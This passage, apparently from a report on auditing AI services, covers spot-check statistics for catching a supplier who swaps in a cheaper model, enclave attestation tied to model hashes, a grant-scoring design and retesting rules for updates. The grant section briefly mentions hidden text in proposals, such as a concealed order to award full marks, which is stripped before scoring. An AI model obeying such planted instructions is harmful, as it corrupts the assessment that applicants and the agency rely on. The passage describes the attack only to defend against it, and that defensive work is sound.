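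With α = 1%, q = 90% and f = 5%, about 5.5% of checks fail, compared with 1% for an honest supplier. The bank can no longer treat a single failure as proof, because an honest supplier has a 45% chance of failing at least one of 60 checks. If the bank waits for three failures, it wrongly accuses an honest supplier about 2% of the time, but it catches the swap 64% of the time instead of 95%. The bank would need about 170 checks and a threshold of five failures to get back to 95%.

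The formula also holds only if the bank samples at random. Suppose the supplier uses the cheaper model for one whole day in every 20, and the bank takes all 60 answers from a single day. The bank then has a 5% chance of picking a day when the cheaper model was used, however many answers it checks. It should sample from the full list of past answers, using random numbers that the supplier cannot predict. It can also challenge answers that look wrong, as South and colleagues suggest, but should count those separately because they reveal little about the rest.

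The bank would need a signed copy of every answer, or the supplier could deny having sent the one that failed. If the model chooses words at random, the supplier would also have to record the random numbers it used. Large suppliers do not appear to offer customers such challenges yet.

### Tying every answer to a hash

An enclave can provide evidence for every answer instead of a sample. In the Inference protocol of *Attestable Audits*, the enclave shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the audit record. Otherwise, it signs each answer.

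Commercial services have begun to offer part of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes Microsoft's Azure Confidential AI Inferencing, which runs a language model inside an enclave. Microsoft provides a policy that outsiders can verify. It lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the standing instructions, so it covers more than a hash of the weights would. Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference that also aims to keep customers' prompts and the model's answers private.

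A customer of such a service learns that an approved version answered, but the supplier decides which versions to approve. If the supplier approves a cheaper model in June, the signatures will still be valid. To detect the change, the bank's software would have to compare the model's hash in each attestation with the one in the evaluator's report, and reject the answer if they differ. This check works only if the report includes a hash, and the published account of Google's double-blind pilot did not include one.

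Slower speed is a weak objection to using an enclave, at least for small models. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 with and without the enclave. With 64 requests at a time, the enclave reduced total throughput by less than 3% but increased the wait for the first token by 16%. With a single request, it reduced throughput by 15%.

Even when the enclave runs the right model, an intermediary such as the small software company can change the question or the answer if it decrypts the bank's invoice before forwarding it. To prevent this, the bank would have to encrypt the invoice so that only the enclave can decrypt it, and receive the signed answer unaltered.

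### Scoring grant proposals with a secret model

Bicakci applies attested inference to a public agency that uses a model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to hide the model and the scoring rules, because applicants would otherwise tailor their proposals to the model. A rejected applicant wants to know that the agency used the rules it had adopted and read the whole proposal.

The agency first signs a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules, instructions and software, and puts it in a public log. When a proposal arrives, the agency records a hash of the original file. It removes invisible content, including hidden text, notes anything suspicious, such as a concealed order to award full marks, and records a hash of the cleaned version. The enclave loads the approved items, scores the cleaned proposal and signs a bundle containing the hashes, the time and the scores.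 A human panel makes the final decision.

On appeal, an independent auditor can compare the bundle with the public list and the applicant's original file. The auditor would notice if the agency had used different rules or changed a score afterwards. Since the cleaning takes place outside the enclave, the auditor would also have to repeat it to check that the agency did not delete a strong paragraph. The bank could give a similar bundle to a customer whose insurance claim it refused.

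Bicakci says that none of this shows the scores are fair or scientifically sound. The agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains the list of approved versions, so Bicakci prefers that an independent body keep it. The design is only a proposal, with no measurements of cost or speed. In April 2026 Bicakci rejected zero-knowledge proofs as too slow for large models, but FlashProve has since weakened that objection.

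### When does an update need a new test?

Most methods for checking a served model test whether it is model A or model B. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a different case, in which a service's behaviour changes but the supplier still considers it the same model. A supplier may change the compression, the standing instructions or a filter and still honestly say that it has not replaced the model.

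Requiring a new test whenever any hash changes would be easy to enforce, but a trivial correction changes a hash as much as a new model does. Even a basic outside audit can take weeks, so a supplier that updates its model every month would often be waiting for one, or would put off useful repairs. But if the supplier alone decides which changes are important, it can call a switch to a cheaper model a minor update.

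A reasonable compromise is to run a short automatic test for every change and a full test when the short one shows a real difference. The bank can make the short test more sensitive by comparing the two versions' answers invoice by invoice. Suppose the old version caught 900 of 1,000 known forgeries and the new one catches 880. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large between the totals would arise by chance about 15% of the time. But suppose the saved answers show that the new version missed 50 forgeries the old one caught, and caught 30 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, those 80 disagreements would split this unevenly only about 3% of the time, so the bank would have good reason to delay the update.

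The bank is the best judge of which changes matter for its own invoices, but it can't test a change it doesn't know about. Its contract could require notice and a new hash for any change to the weights, compression, instructions, filters or tools, and let the bank stay on the old version until it has run its test. An urgent security repair should not have to wait for the test. The bank could accept it and have staff review large payments until the results are in.

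When many buyers rely on a score, the evaluator should decide when it expires, under a rule it publishes before the test. Frequent retesting is cheaper in an enclave than with zero-knowledge proofs, because the insurers can keep their 1,000 invoices secret and reuse them for every version.
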